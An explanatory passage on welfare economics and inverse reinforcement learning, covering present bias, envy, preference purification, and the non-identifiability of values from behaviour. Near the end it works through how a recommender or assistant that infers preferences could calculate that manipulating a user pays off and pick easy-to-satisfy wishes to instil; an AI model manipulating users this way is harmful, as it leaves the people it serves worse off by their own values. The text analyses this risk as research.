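Careless answering could explain this result too, since answers drawn towards the middle of a scale also respond too little to the length of the delay. But neither explanation easily fits Toussaert's participants, who had no discounting to calculate and asked to be kept from the story far more often than they asked to be made to read it.

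## Decide whether the term is something valued or a mistake

A woman can eat a snack that gives her 10 units of utility now and takes away 12 tomorrow. Her β is 0.7 and, for simplicity, her δ is 1. With the snack in front of her, it is worth 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6, so she eats it. If she had decided yesterday, β would have reduced the pleasure and the loss equally, and she would have refused. Without extra weight on the present, the snack is worth 10 − 12 = −2.

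Suppose that a β of 0.7 has passed every test so far. It predicts when she snacks and what she pays to avoid temptation, and the pattern disappears in tasks without delay. She may value immediate pleasure for its own sake, in which case the snack leaves her 1.6 better off. Or she may be giving tomorrow too little weight by her own standards, in which case it leaves her 2 worse off. Both readings use the same formula, so they predict the same choices in every experiment. Choices between menus don't distinguish them either, because if she pays today to keep tomorrow's snack out of reach, she may be preventing an error or imposing today's taste on tomorrow.

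The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. A tax of 2 units, payable when she buys the snack, would stop her from eating it. The tax deprives her of 1.6 units if she values immediacy, but saves her 2 units if her impatience is a mistake.

### Trusting the choice or the plan

The simplest criterion is to accept what the person does. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) treat welfare as synonymous with choice. If their model implied that smokers should want a higher cigarette tax and smokers voted against it, they would conclude that the model was wrong. They object that economists who judge present-biased people by how those people rank options in advance may recommend a tax that those people would never choose.

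But the woman makes opposite choices on different days, so "accept her choice" doesn't determine which choice to accept. Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the contradiction by judging her welfare from her choice of menu. But she also chooses the menu on a particular day, and they have to assume that nothing tempts her then.

Many economists who use the beta formula instead accept the ranking she makes in advance. They drop β when they judge her welfare, which makes the snack worth −2. They usually argue that distance protects her judgement from temptation. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out the opposite argument, that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and intellectualise it too much from afar. Asking her which of her two decisions should count would not resolve this, because she would have to answer before the snack arrived, and her answer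 would be one more choice made at a distance.

People may not even have a single ranking of the options when they choose in advance. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a field experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let workers choose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers chose unhealthy snacks more often when they decided in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than when they decided after lunch.

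A calm person can also misjudge what she will want. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, cite a study that asked long-term heroin addicts what they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Addicts who had recently had a dose offered less than addicts who were craving one, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings they don't currently feel, which would make the calmer addicts' valuation the mistaken one.

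Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, uses distance more carefully. People who take a smaller payment now often wait for a larger one when both are delayed, so Noor infers that delayed temptations are easier to resist. As options move further into the future, a person's choices between them should therefore come closer to her own view of what is best, and Noor defines the ranking she endorses as the limit of those choices. In the beta formula, the woman's choices reach that limit as soon as the snack is a day away, so the ranking she endorses puts refusing it above eating it.

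This method does not require a day without temptation. Noor doubts that such a day exists, since a dieter may be tempted in the morning just by thinking about a restaurant that serves burgers. If so, her failure to avoid the restaurant would be a symptom of temptation rather than evidence against it. He mentions alcoholics and heroin addicts who say they want a drug that would help them abstain, but then stop taking it.

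Noor still has to assume that the woman's choices in advance reflect her judgement, and that the added pull of an immediate option is temptation. If the woman values immediacy itself, her advance choices show only what she prefers when neither option is immediate.

### Better only if never passed over

Bernheim and Rangel use her choices across all admissible situations rather than one day's ranking. They count one option as better than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available in any of those situations. A situation is the set of options plus circumstances, such as the time of the choice or the order of a list, that may affect what she chooses but that the economist considers irrelevant to her welfare.

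The woman eats the snack if she decides today and refuses it if she decides a day ahead, so neither eating nor refusing is better by this rule. The rule can still rank the two choices for other snacks. Suppose these two times of decision are the only admissible situations and the pleasure is always 10. If tomorrow's cost is below 10, she eats the snack whichever day she decides, and if the cost is above 10/0.7, or about 14.3, she always refuses it. The rule ranks neither choice above the other only when the cost is between 10 and 14.3. With a β of 0.95, that range would shrink to between 10 and about 10.5. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their criterion approaches the standard one as inconsistencies become small.

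The rule also works for the car buyer's cycle of X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. If she picks X when all three are on offer, the rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but leaves X and Z unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. The rule would produce a full cycle only if she rejected every car when all three were on offer. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion that always respects choice settles more cases than theirs.

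An economist can't determine from choices alone which situations are admissible, or even what the options are. If "the snack, chosen today" and "the snack, chosen yesterday" are different options, the woman's choices don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else chose for her. The snack's taste would, so it is part of the option, but the day she decided would not, so it is part of the circumstances.

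They would exclude situations in which a person misunderstands her options because of inattention, poor memory or a bad forecast. Evidence from psychology and neuroscience can help identify these situations. They count a choice as a mistake if she makes it in such a situation and it conflicts with her choices elsewhere. The tourists who look the wrong way in London make a mistake in this sense, and so does the woman if she forgets about tomorrow's cost. But if she knows that the snack will cost her 12 and gives that cost a weight of 0.7, she hasn't misunderstood anything, and it remains unclear whether the weight reflects something she values or a mistake.

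The advance ranking has more authority if an economist instead counts only decisions that settle a whole plan at once and ignores those that people make in stages. Bernheim and Rangel show that, for ordinary spending and saving, the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the very beginning. For example, one plan might offer a slightly worse breakfast today and no snack tomorrow, and another the usual breakfast today and the snack tomorrow. The woman has to choose between them before breakfast, when she prefers to go without the snack, so no later choice can contradict her. If breakfast is the same in both plans, she can also choose tomorrow, and the conflict returns. Whether the rule can rank the plans therefore depends on a slight difference in breakfast.

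### Inferring the mistake and the preference together

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that no number of observed choices can reveal welfare without further assumptions. In their most extreme example, a woman always chooses cake over a painful early death. She might still be best off when death is her only option, if merely having a way to avoid it made her life worse. No choice could reveal this, because giving her a choice would also give her a way out, so we have to rely on common sense to rule it out.

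They make the same objection to welfare conclusions based on menus. A woman might be happier without candy in reach but never arrange this herself, because that would mean admitting she is weak. She would always choose the menu with candy, just like someone who isn't tempted by it.

Kőszegi and Rabin therefore want economists to state their assumptions and then use choices to infer preferences and mistakes together. They start with a case where the preference is obvious. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads three times, and a woman prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. When she hasn't seen any flips, she prefers the second bet. If money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that tails is due after three heads.

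The economist can use that mistake to interpret a less obvious choice. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one that gives 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She expects tails, so she is giving up a fruit to get oranges instead of apples, and she must like oranges more. The choice reveals this preference even though the coin is fair and she gains nothing by the sacrifice.

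This method could uncover an error of fact in the snack example. Somebody with no present bias would also value the snack at 1.6 if they expected tomorrow's cost to be 8.4 instead of 12. An economist could offer the woman bets on how she will feel tomorrow, assuming only that she wants to win. If she bets as though the cost will be 8.4, she has misjudged it, and few people would dispute that her choice is a mistake. If her bets match the true cost, the economist needs another assumption to call the weight of 0.7 an error.

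Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that a theorist can turn any mistake into a taste, for instance by supposing that the woman enjoys betting on tails after three heads. They prefer to explain her bet as a mistake because that explanation predicts how she will treat other gambles. The mistake explanation mostly loses this advantage in the snack example, because "she enjoys immediate pleasure" and "she is too impatient" lead to the same predictions.

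They also doubt that any data could show whether she would have been happier choosing differently from the same menu. They think welfare economics should compare situations instead. Measurements of well-being might show whether she is better off with the snack on offer or without it, even if nobody can establish that eating it was a mistake.

### The rational agent inside

When people's choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists try to reconstruct what those people would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante and colleagues, following Daniel Hausman, call this preference purification. For example, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor deciding for an unconscious patient. The patient has answered questions about risky treatments, but the answers don't fit expected utility theory. The three propose fitting prospect theory to the answers,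 then replacing the estimated probability weights and loss aversion with the neutral values that expected utility theory implies. Economists who judge the snack from a distance do the same with present bias when they estimate a β of 0.7 and replace it with 1.

Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell. Economists explain the shell in detail, but not how the agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Such a large difference is hard to justify, but we can't tell from it which value is too high or too low.

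To test the idea of an inner agent, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They then suppose that he has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. Joe now knows everything about the effects of cake and fruit, but those facts may not determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front. Similarly, if the woman reasoned perfectly, she would know that the snack adds 10 now and subtracts 12 tomorrow, but she might not know how much weight tomorrow deserves, and perfect self-control would not help until she knew which ranking to follow.

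Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's criticism does not apply to every claim of error. They accept that a household that pays more than it needs to for exactly the same energy is probably making a mistake, because tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. They also moderated their account of Hausman, who had defended purification as a way to measure welfare. *On the Econ within* (2016), their reply to him, acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticised.

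Bernheim and Rangel's defence is that their rule needs no inner agent. They think choices may deserve respect "because they are choices", whether or not they reflect a deeper objective. Infante and colleagues consider the rule similar to purification, since it discards choices made when someone's reasoning was impaired. But Bernheim and Rangel don't assume that the remaining choices will agree, and they leave options unranked when those choices conflict. The criticism is therefore more damaging to economists who replace β with 1 than to those who leave the snack unranked.

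In *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden developed an alternative that judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. By that standard, the shop should probably stock the snack, and whether the woman eats it is up to her. That standard is less attractive if she would pay to have the snack removed. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that his alternative has its own limitations. Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands the criticism if economists rethink the normative basis of measuring welfare. In her view, Sugden's objections therefore don't justify a proposal as radical as his.

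Others want to keep purification but drop the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes rationality as a way of reasoning from rationality as a structure, and uses the structural kind to explain purification. On this account, consistency can be a standard for a person's preferences even if no part of her mind already meets it. But consistency alone doesn't determine how the woman should change, because she could become consistent in two ways. If she gave every day equal weight, she would refuse the snack whenever asked. If she instead reduced utility by 30% for each day of delay, the snack would be worth 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 today and 0.7 × 10 − 0.49 × 12 = 1.12 a day ahead, so she would always accept it.

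### Envy that is not a mistake

Suppose that the woman who refused 2 out of 10 has an α of 0.5 in every task, understands the payoffs, and stands by her choices afterwards. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, she is better off when both people get nothing than when she gets 2 and the other person gets 8. An economist may accept this and still ask whether her envy should count when a policy affects other people too.

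Suppose a rich man could receive another 6 units without anyone else receiving less. Each poorer person with an α of 0.5 who compares herself with him loses 3 units of utility. If we can add utilities across people, two such losses equal his gain and three exceed it. The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian, so he wanted society to promote everyone's utility, but he refused to count losses of this kind. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he first corrected people's preferences for factual errors and careless reasoning. He then excluded antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person doesn't require helping her hurt another.

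One objection is that ignoring envy can lead society to choose what everyone likes less. Suppose that two people with an α of 0.5 and no guilt can have 5 units each, or toss a coin that gives 9 to one of them and 2 to the other. The toss gives each of them 5.5 units on average. But the loser's utility is 2 − 0.5 × 7 = −1.5, so the toss is worth only (9 − 1.5)/2 = 3.75 to each, and both prefer the equal split. A planner who ignores their envy chooses the toss. Harsanyi's own mathematical argument for utilitarianism relied on respecting unanimous preferences. He could reply that this requirement applies only after the antisocial part of people's preferences has been removed, but then the argument no longer supports satisfying the preferences people actually have.

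Ignoring envy may also mean ignoring real distress. The philosopher R. M. Hare, another utilitarian, counted malicious preferences like any others and expected the interests of their victims to outweigh them in practice, but the example of the three onlookers shows that this depends on the numbers.

Harsanyi's proposal also requires the economist to know people's motives, but envy may not be evident from their choices. Kőszegi and Rabin note that a person may hate doing worse than others but never act on it, because she would feel even worse about hurting them. They also describe people who move to a richer neighbourhood and become less happy because they lose status. Some may have foreseen this but refused to let envy guide them, while others may have wrongly expected to keep comparing themselves with their old neighbours.

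When people do act, the weight on being behind (α) can include resentment or a principled objection to unfairness as well as envy. Harsanyi would exclude envy and resentment as antisocial, but an objection to unfairness is not obviously antisocial. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed disregarding all preferences about what other people receive, which would avoid this difficulty. An economist could then set α to zero without asking what it represents, but she would also have to disregard generosity and any wish for a fair division.

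## Infer values from choices when a person's errors are unknown

Suppose the woman who refused 2 out of 10 lets a software assistant bargain for her. The assistant has a record of every offer she has answered but no description of what she wants, so it has to infer this from her choices, some of which may have been mistakes.

Machine-learning researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, and the program learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares it to revealed preference in economics and distinguishes two uses for the inferred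 reward function. A program that only imitates somebody can use any reward function that produces the right behaviour, but an assistant that acts for the woman needs one that describes what she wants.

### From choices back to rewards

No algorithm can do this without a model of how people turn rewards into actions. The simplest model says that people always choose the best action. A more common one, Boltzmann rationality, allows for random errors:

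probability of an action ∝ e^(b · value of the action)

The precision b measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high b she almost never errs.

Suppose the woman refuses 2 out of 10 in 73% of cases. Under this model, b times the difference in value between refusing and accepting must be 1. Refusing is worth 0, and by the envy formula accepting is worth 2 − 6α. If b = 1, accepting is worth −1 and α is 0.5. If b = 0.5, accepting is worth −2 and α is 2/3. Her responses to an offer of 3 out of 10 can show which pair is right, because she would accept it in 73% of cases under the first pair and 54% under the second.

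Inferring values from choices works if the person's errors are random. If she has a systematic bias, the algorithm will count the bias as part of what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what this person values.

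Some ambiguity remains even for people who make no errors. Suppose a person's future rewards lose 10% of their value with each step, which is a discount factor of 0.9. She gets a bonus of 0.9 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1 for leaving it at the next step. When she enters, the penalty is one step away, so it counts as 0.9 and cancels the bonus. Her best route is the same with or without the bonus and penalty, so an observer can't tell from her route whether they are there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the general result, worked out by both economists and machine-learning researchers, that even perfect behaviour determines rewards only up to additions of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that discounting, rewards and beliefs can't all be inferred from behaviour without further restrictions.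 But an economist who already knows the reward, such as 1 for a server who wins a game and 0 for one who loses, can use the choices to infer beliefs instead.

Watching more than one person can help. Someone with a discount factor of 0.8 would count the penalty for leaving as only 0.8, so the bonus would make the room more attractive to her by 0.1. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies two experts who share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or their surroundings. Observing only one expert leaves one number undetermined for every state, but observing both can determine the whole reward function, up to a constant added everywhere. The paper gives an exact condition for when it does. The method fails if part of the world changes regardless of what anyone does. For example,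 people's actions can't show how much they enjoy sunshine if they have no influence on the weather.

All these results assume that the experts choose optimally, apart from some deliberate variety in their actions. The assistant can't assume that about the woman.

### Three readings of one refusal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into a policy. (This planner is unrelated to the far-sighted planner in planner-doer models.) The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy.

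The woman refuses offers below a quarter of the total and accepts offers above it. At least three pairs produce this behaviour, and refusing has a value of 0 in each.

| Reading | What she values | How she chooses | Value of accepting 2 out of 10 | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | x − 0.5 · max(y − x, 0) | Picks the highest value | −1 | Refuse |
| Misfiring anger | x | Picks the highest value, except that offers below a quarter make her angry and she refuses them | 2 | Accept |
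| Reversed | 0.5 · max(y − x, 0) − x | Picks the lowest value | 1 | Accept |

If the envy reading is right, the assistant should copy her. If the anger reading is right, it should take the money that her temper costs her. If the reversed reading is right, it should do the opposite of whatever she does, including turning down an equal split.

Suppose the assistant considers only envy and anger, and gives envy a probability of q. Accepting then has an expected value of −q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q, so it should accept unless q is above 2/3. More data on her answers will never change q, because the two readings predict the same answer to every offer. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but a physicist can use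 either because both give the same forecasts. The assistant has to choose between its two readings because it will act on what it takes the woman's values to be.

A comment below the post gives two more worrying examples. An assistant might conclude that a man who drinks a lot of coffee would rather drink less, and help him cut down. It might also conclude that people who have never tried heroin are making a mistake, because those who try it act as if they want more.

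### The argument in general

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has a complete and accurate policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. Watching the person would therefore add no information.

They first show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The woman's answers are therefore compatible with her loving money, hating money or caring only about rain.

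The assistant therefore can't guarantee that it will avoid a large error. Its regret is the most reward it could have obtained minus the reward it does obtain. Suppose it can rule out neither a reward function R nor its reverse, −R. Under R, its regret is the best possible result minus its own result. Under −R, the worst result becomes the best, so its regret is its own result minus the worst. The two regrets add up to the distance between best and worst, so at least one of them is half that distance or more. If R is the reward function with the greatest such distance, that is half the largest regret any policy could have.

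For instance, suppose accepting is worth 1 and refusing −1, or the reverse. An assistant that always accepts has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, half the maximum, and no policy can guarantee less.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. A program for any compatible pair can also generate the policy, since it only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three degenerate pairs need hardly anything beyond the policy:

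- A planner that ignores rewards and always produces the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The pair that rewards whatever the person does uses the trivial utility function again, and under it she is perfectly rational. These pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair, so preferring simpler pairs does not rule them out.

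We can't rule out the reversed reading by choosing the simpler account either. A programmer can turn the envy reading into the reversed one by adding a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner. The same two signs reverse any sensible account of a person, so the reversed account is always about as simple as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that sensible accounts are much more complicated than the degenerate pairs, because a sensible account has to say how strong each bias is and when it occurs. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can change how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, and it depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account takes a single character. A reviewer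 for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, objected that the submitted version had not justified this assumption, but found the reply convincing. The difficulty with reversed accounts remains even if the conjecture is false.

### Which assumptions break the tie

The theorem is so general because it places no limits on the planner. An economist who can choose any planner after seeing the behaviour can fit everything, just as she can by redescribing the outcomes afterwards. In both cases, the remedy is to commit to a description in advance. Suppose she says beforehand that the woman refuses the money only while angry, and that the anger lasts an hour. She can test this by letting the woman answer a day after hearing the offer. If the woman still refuses the offer of 2 out of 10, this planner is wrong. The economist could then propose that the anger lasts a week, but she would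 have to acknowledge this as a new planner and test it too.

Such tests can reject any planner that makes a definite prediction, but not one that only lists everything the woman does. To exclude that planner, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions: beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They see "no reason for despair" in their result, because there is much room between assuming perfect rationality and assuming nothing.

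Two modest assumptions exclude the strangest pairs. The first is that when the woman chooses between 5 units and 3 units for herself, with nobody else involved, she takes the amount she values more. This rules out the reversed reading, on which she values 3 units more, and the reward function that is 0 everywhere. The second is that an outcome has the same value whatever the alternative was. This rules out a reward of 1 for whatever she does, because 3 units would then have a reward of 1 when the alternative is 1 unit but 0 when the alternative is 5.

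It would be hard to reject these assumptions and still mean anything by "value". If everything a person did defeated her own aims, and she never noticed or complained, she would not have those aims in any ordinary sense. But the assumptions do not distinguish envy from anger, because the woman prefers more money to less on both readings.

What she says when asked is also part of her behaviour, so it is evidence of her values only if the assistant assumes that she knows them and reports them honestly. That assumption is reasonable in many cases, but it is doubtful for envy.

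The assistant could also rely on how other people would judge the woman's wishes and mistakes. People constantly make such judgments about one another, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite studies that show the limits of this agreement. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice in Allais's problem and sometimes changed their minds when they heard an argument. Nearly everyone would agree that the woman prefers 5 units to 3, but they would probably agree less readily on whether her anger at a stingy offer expresses her values or interferes with them.

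Evidence about how a person decides can also help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and stays in the game against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would still have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that. Interpreting brain scans requires the same kind of assumption, with no labels to go by.

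### Inferring values and errors together

Researchers had begun to build such assumptions into algorithms before Armstrong and Mindermann wrote. Evans and colleagues described a person by her preferences, her beliefs about the world, her random errors, whether she foresees her own lapses, and the strength k of her hyperbolic discounting. This discounting divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Their algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of these features are, given what she did.

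In their example, people walk through a small town to find lunch. One heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She probably wanted the café and didn't expect to be tempted. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop, as someone who knew her weakness would. The algorithm was then given three observations of one person, who chose doughnuts twice and took the long way to the café once. It calculated a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A standard algorithm treated the detour as noise and concluded that she preferred doughnuts.

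Evans and colleagues compared this with the judgements of 50 people, of whom 54% thought she preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the algorithm. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the walker's past explained her route in their own words. They mentioned ordinary preferences and false beliefs, such as not knowing about a nearer doughnut shop, more than temptation. The algorithm ranked the explanations similarly. But agreement with people's judgements shows only that the algorithm is built on the same assumptions, and Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard.

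Knowing the exact form of someone's bias may still not be enough to infer their values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a utility of −1, exercising at the next step has a utility of −16, and the benefits one step later have a utility of 30. A person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 values the plan in advance at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. If she foresees this, she doesn't buy the membership.

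Now suppose the benefits are worth only 10 to a second person. She also buys nothing, and would also go home if given a membership. Without discounting, the gym is worth 30 − 17 = 13 to the first person and 10 − 17 = −7 to the second. An assistant meant to correct for impatience should send the first to the gym and leave the second at home, but it can't tell them apart because they behave identically. Random errors would help distinguish them in this example, because the first person would exercise by mistake more often. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the problem remains even when people make random errors and the algorithm models their discounting correctly.

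Researchers can try to learn a person's errors instead of specifying them by hand. Rohin Shah and colleagues did this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps. They concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate's longer paper. The approach also requires assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann mention two that researchers have used. One is that people are nearly rational apart from noise. The other is that the algorithm can first learn the planner from examples in which the reward is known.

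An experimenter could try the second with the woman by asking her to bargain for a charity and earn it as much as possible. If she still refuses offers of 2 out of 10, her refusals work against a goal she has accepted. This supports the anger reading, but only if she fully adopts the goal and makes the same errors when bargaining for a charity as for herself.

More recent work clarifies what each assumption lets us infer. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes that people plan with a simplified picture of their task, and estimates which features they tend to leave out. It gives what it calls preliminary answers on when behaviour can reveal these tendencies. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning what works. If we assume only that her average losses from mistakes shrink towards zero, her behaviour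 reveals her favourite action in each situation but not, in general, how she ranks the others. If her errors follow the Boltzmann pattern, an algorithm can estimate her rewards with a guaranteed accuracy that depends on how often she visits each situation. But this is a strange assumption for a learner, because she would already need to know the value of every action to follow the pattern exactly.

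In games, inferring a player's values from their choices also depends on the other players. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) still relies on some players being approximately optimal, but it infers rewards that would lead to roughly the same responses rather than the players' exact rewards.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) suggests intervening as well as observing. People with confirmation bias give too little weight to disappointing results, so they may stay with an option they would otherwise abandon. An observer can't distinguish this from a real preference for the option, however long she watches, but she can if she runs a series of trials that pay nothing. Economists have long done something similar by changing a proposer's alternatives or removing the other player. The result applies to biases that work through beliefs, and it still requires a precise description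 of the bias.

### When the model of errors is slightly wrong

Every model of human error will be wrong to some degree. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred values.

One measure of the distance between two reward functions runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same way. At 0.5, the two are almost unrelated. If an algorithm's assumptions about the discount factor or about how actions lead to outcomes are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed, for the usual models, to be within 0.5 of the true one. Small inaccuracies in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging.

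In the example of the room with the bonus, suppose the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the true factor is 0.89. At 0.9, a bonus of 900 for entering the room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it cancel out, so the algorithm may include both in the reward function. At 0.89, the penalty counts as 890, so an assistant that acts on the inferred rewards will calculate a gain of 10 from walking in and out of a room that the person doesn't care about.

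A wrong value for the precision b does no such harm in Skalse and Abate's analysis. They allow any reward function, so the error only multiplies all the rewards by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. In the earlier example, halving b changed the woman's α from 0.5 to 2/3 because the envy formula fixes the weight on her own money at 1. That weight can't be rescaled to offset the error, so an economist who sees only one offer adjusts α instead.

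These results describe the worst case. A sensible programmer would not let an algorithm add a bonus of 900 without evidence. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these problems, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward function. According to their longer paper, Lawrence Chan and colleagues confirmed in 2021 experiments that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but also found that the errors shrink as the models improve.

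### Reading engagement as preference

Recommender systems infer the preferences of enormous numbers of people. Evans and colleagues mention social networks, which use people's past behaviour to choose the stories and advertisements they see. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have argued that a platform that relies on past behaviour can fail its users even if its operators sincerely want to serve them, because people often choose things in the moment that they don't want on reflection.

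Suppose each short video gives a user 3 units of pleasure now and costs her 4 later, in lost sleep. With a present bias of β = 0.7, the next video is always worth 3 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, so she watches twenty. She also reads one article, which gives her 1 unit now and 2 later. A platform that infers her preferences from these counts would conclude that she likes videos twenty times as much as articles. If she values immediacy for its own sake, the videos were worth 20 × 0.2 = 4 to her and the article 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4. If her impatience is a mistake, the videos were worth −20 and the article 3. The count is a poor measure of value in both cases, and in the second it treats videos that harmed her as a benefit.

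Inferring values from choices is harder when the system can also influence its users. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a program may show somebody a manipulative advertisement, see her buy the product and infer that she really likes it. In their terms, either she now values the product, or the advertisement has overridden her unchanged values.

Even a small probability of the first explanation can make manipulation look worthwhile. Suppose that a user left alone gets a reward of 0.50. If the system manipulates her, she gets 0.48 by her original values, but 1.00 if she has truly come to value what it shows her. If the system assigns a 5% probability to that change in her values, the expected reward from manipulating her is 0.05 × 1.00 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.506, which is more than 0.50. The system will therefore manipulate her, even though it assigns a 95% probability to making her worse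 off. The incentive is stronger still because the system can choose which new wish to create, and will look for one that is easy to satisfy.

### Language models with instructed values

Researchers never know a person's true values, so they can't directly check what they infer about them. Language models allow a partial check, because researchers can tell them what to value. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) instructions for 24 sets of priorities. The models then played three games with a partner whose rule of play they knew. In one game, players contribute to a common pot. In another, they contribute to avoid a possible loss, and in the third, they draw on a shared resource that can run out.

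The researchers described what a model values with the function

U = [m · ((1 − a) · X + a · Y) − g · |X − Y| + e · E] / 10

X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's money and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, g and e apply to money, the payoff gap and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The share a is the fraction of the money weight that goes to the partner's money. For a player who is behind, the envy formula with α = 0.5 corresponds to m = 2/3, g = 1/3 and a = 0. A negative g represents a taste for inequality.

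Five more parameters describe errors. They cover how reliably the model picks better actions, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random. Abels and colleagues estimated all the parameters together because a small contribution to the pot could result from indifference to the partner or from poor planning.

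When the models had no instructions about values, the payoff gap had a weight close to zero in all three games, so a term for envy or guilt would have explained little. The models also completed 15 standard choice tasks of the kind economists use to measure preferences. In these tasks, they seemed to value the partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, which remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan.

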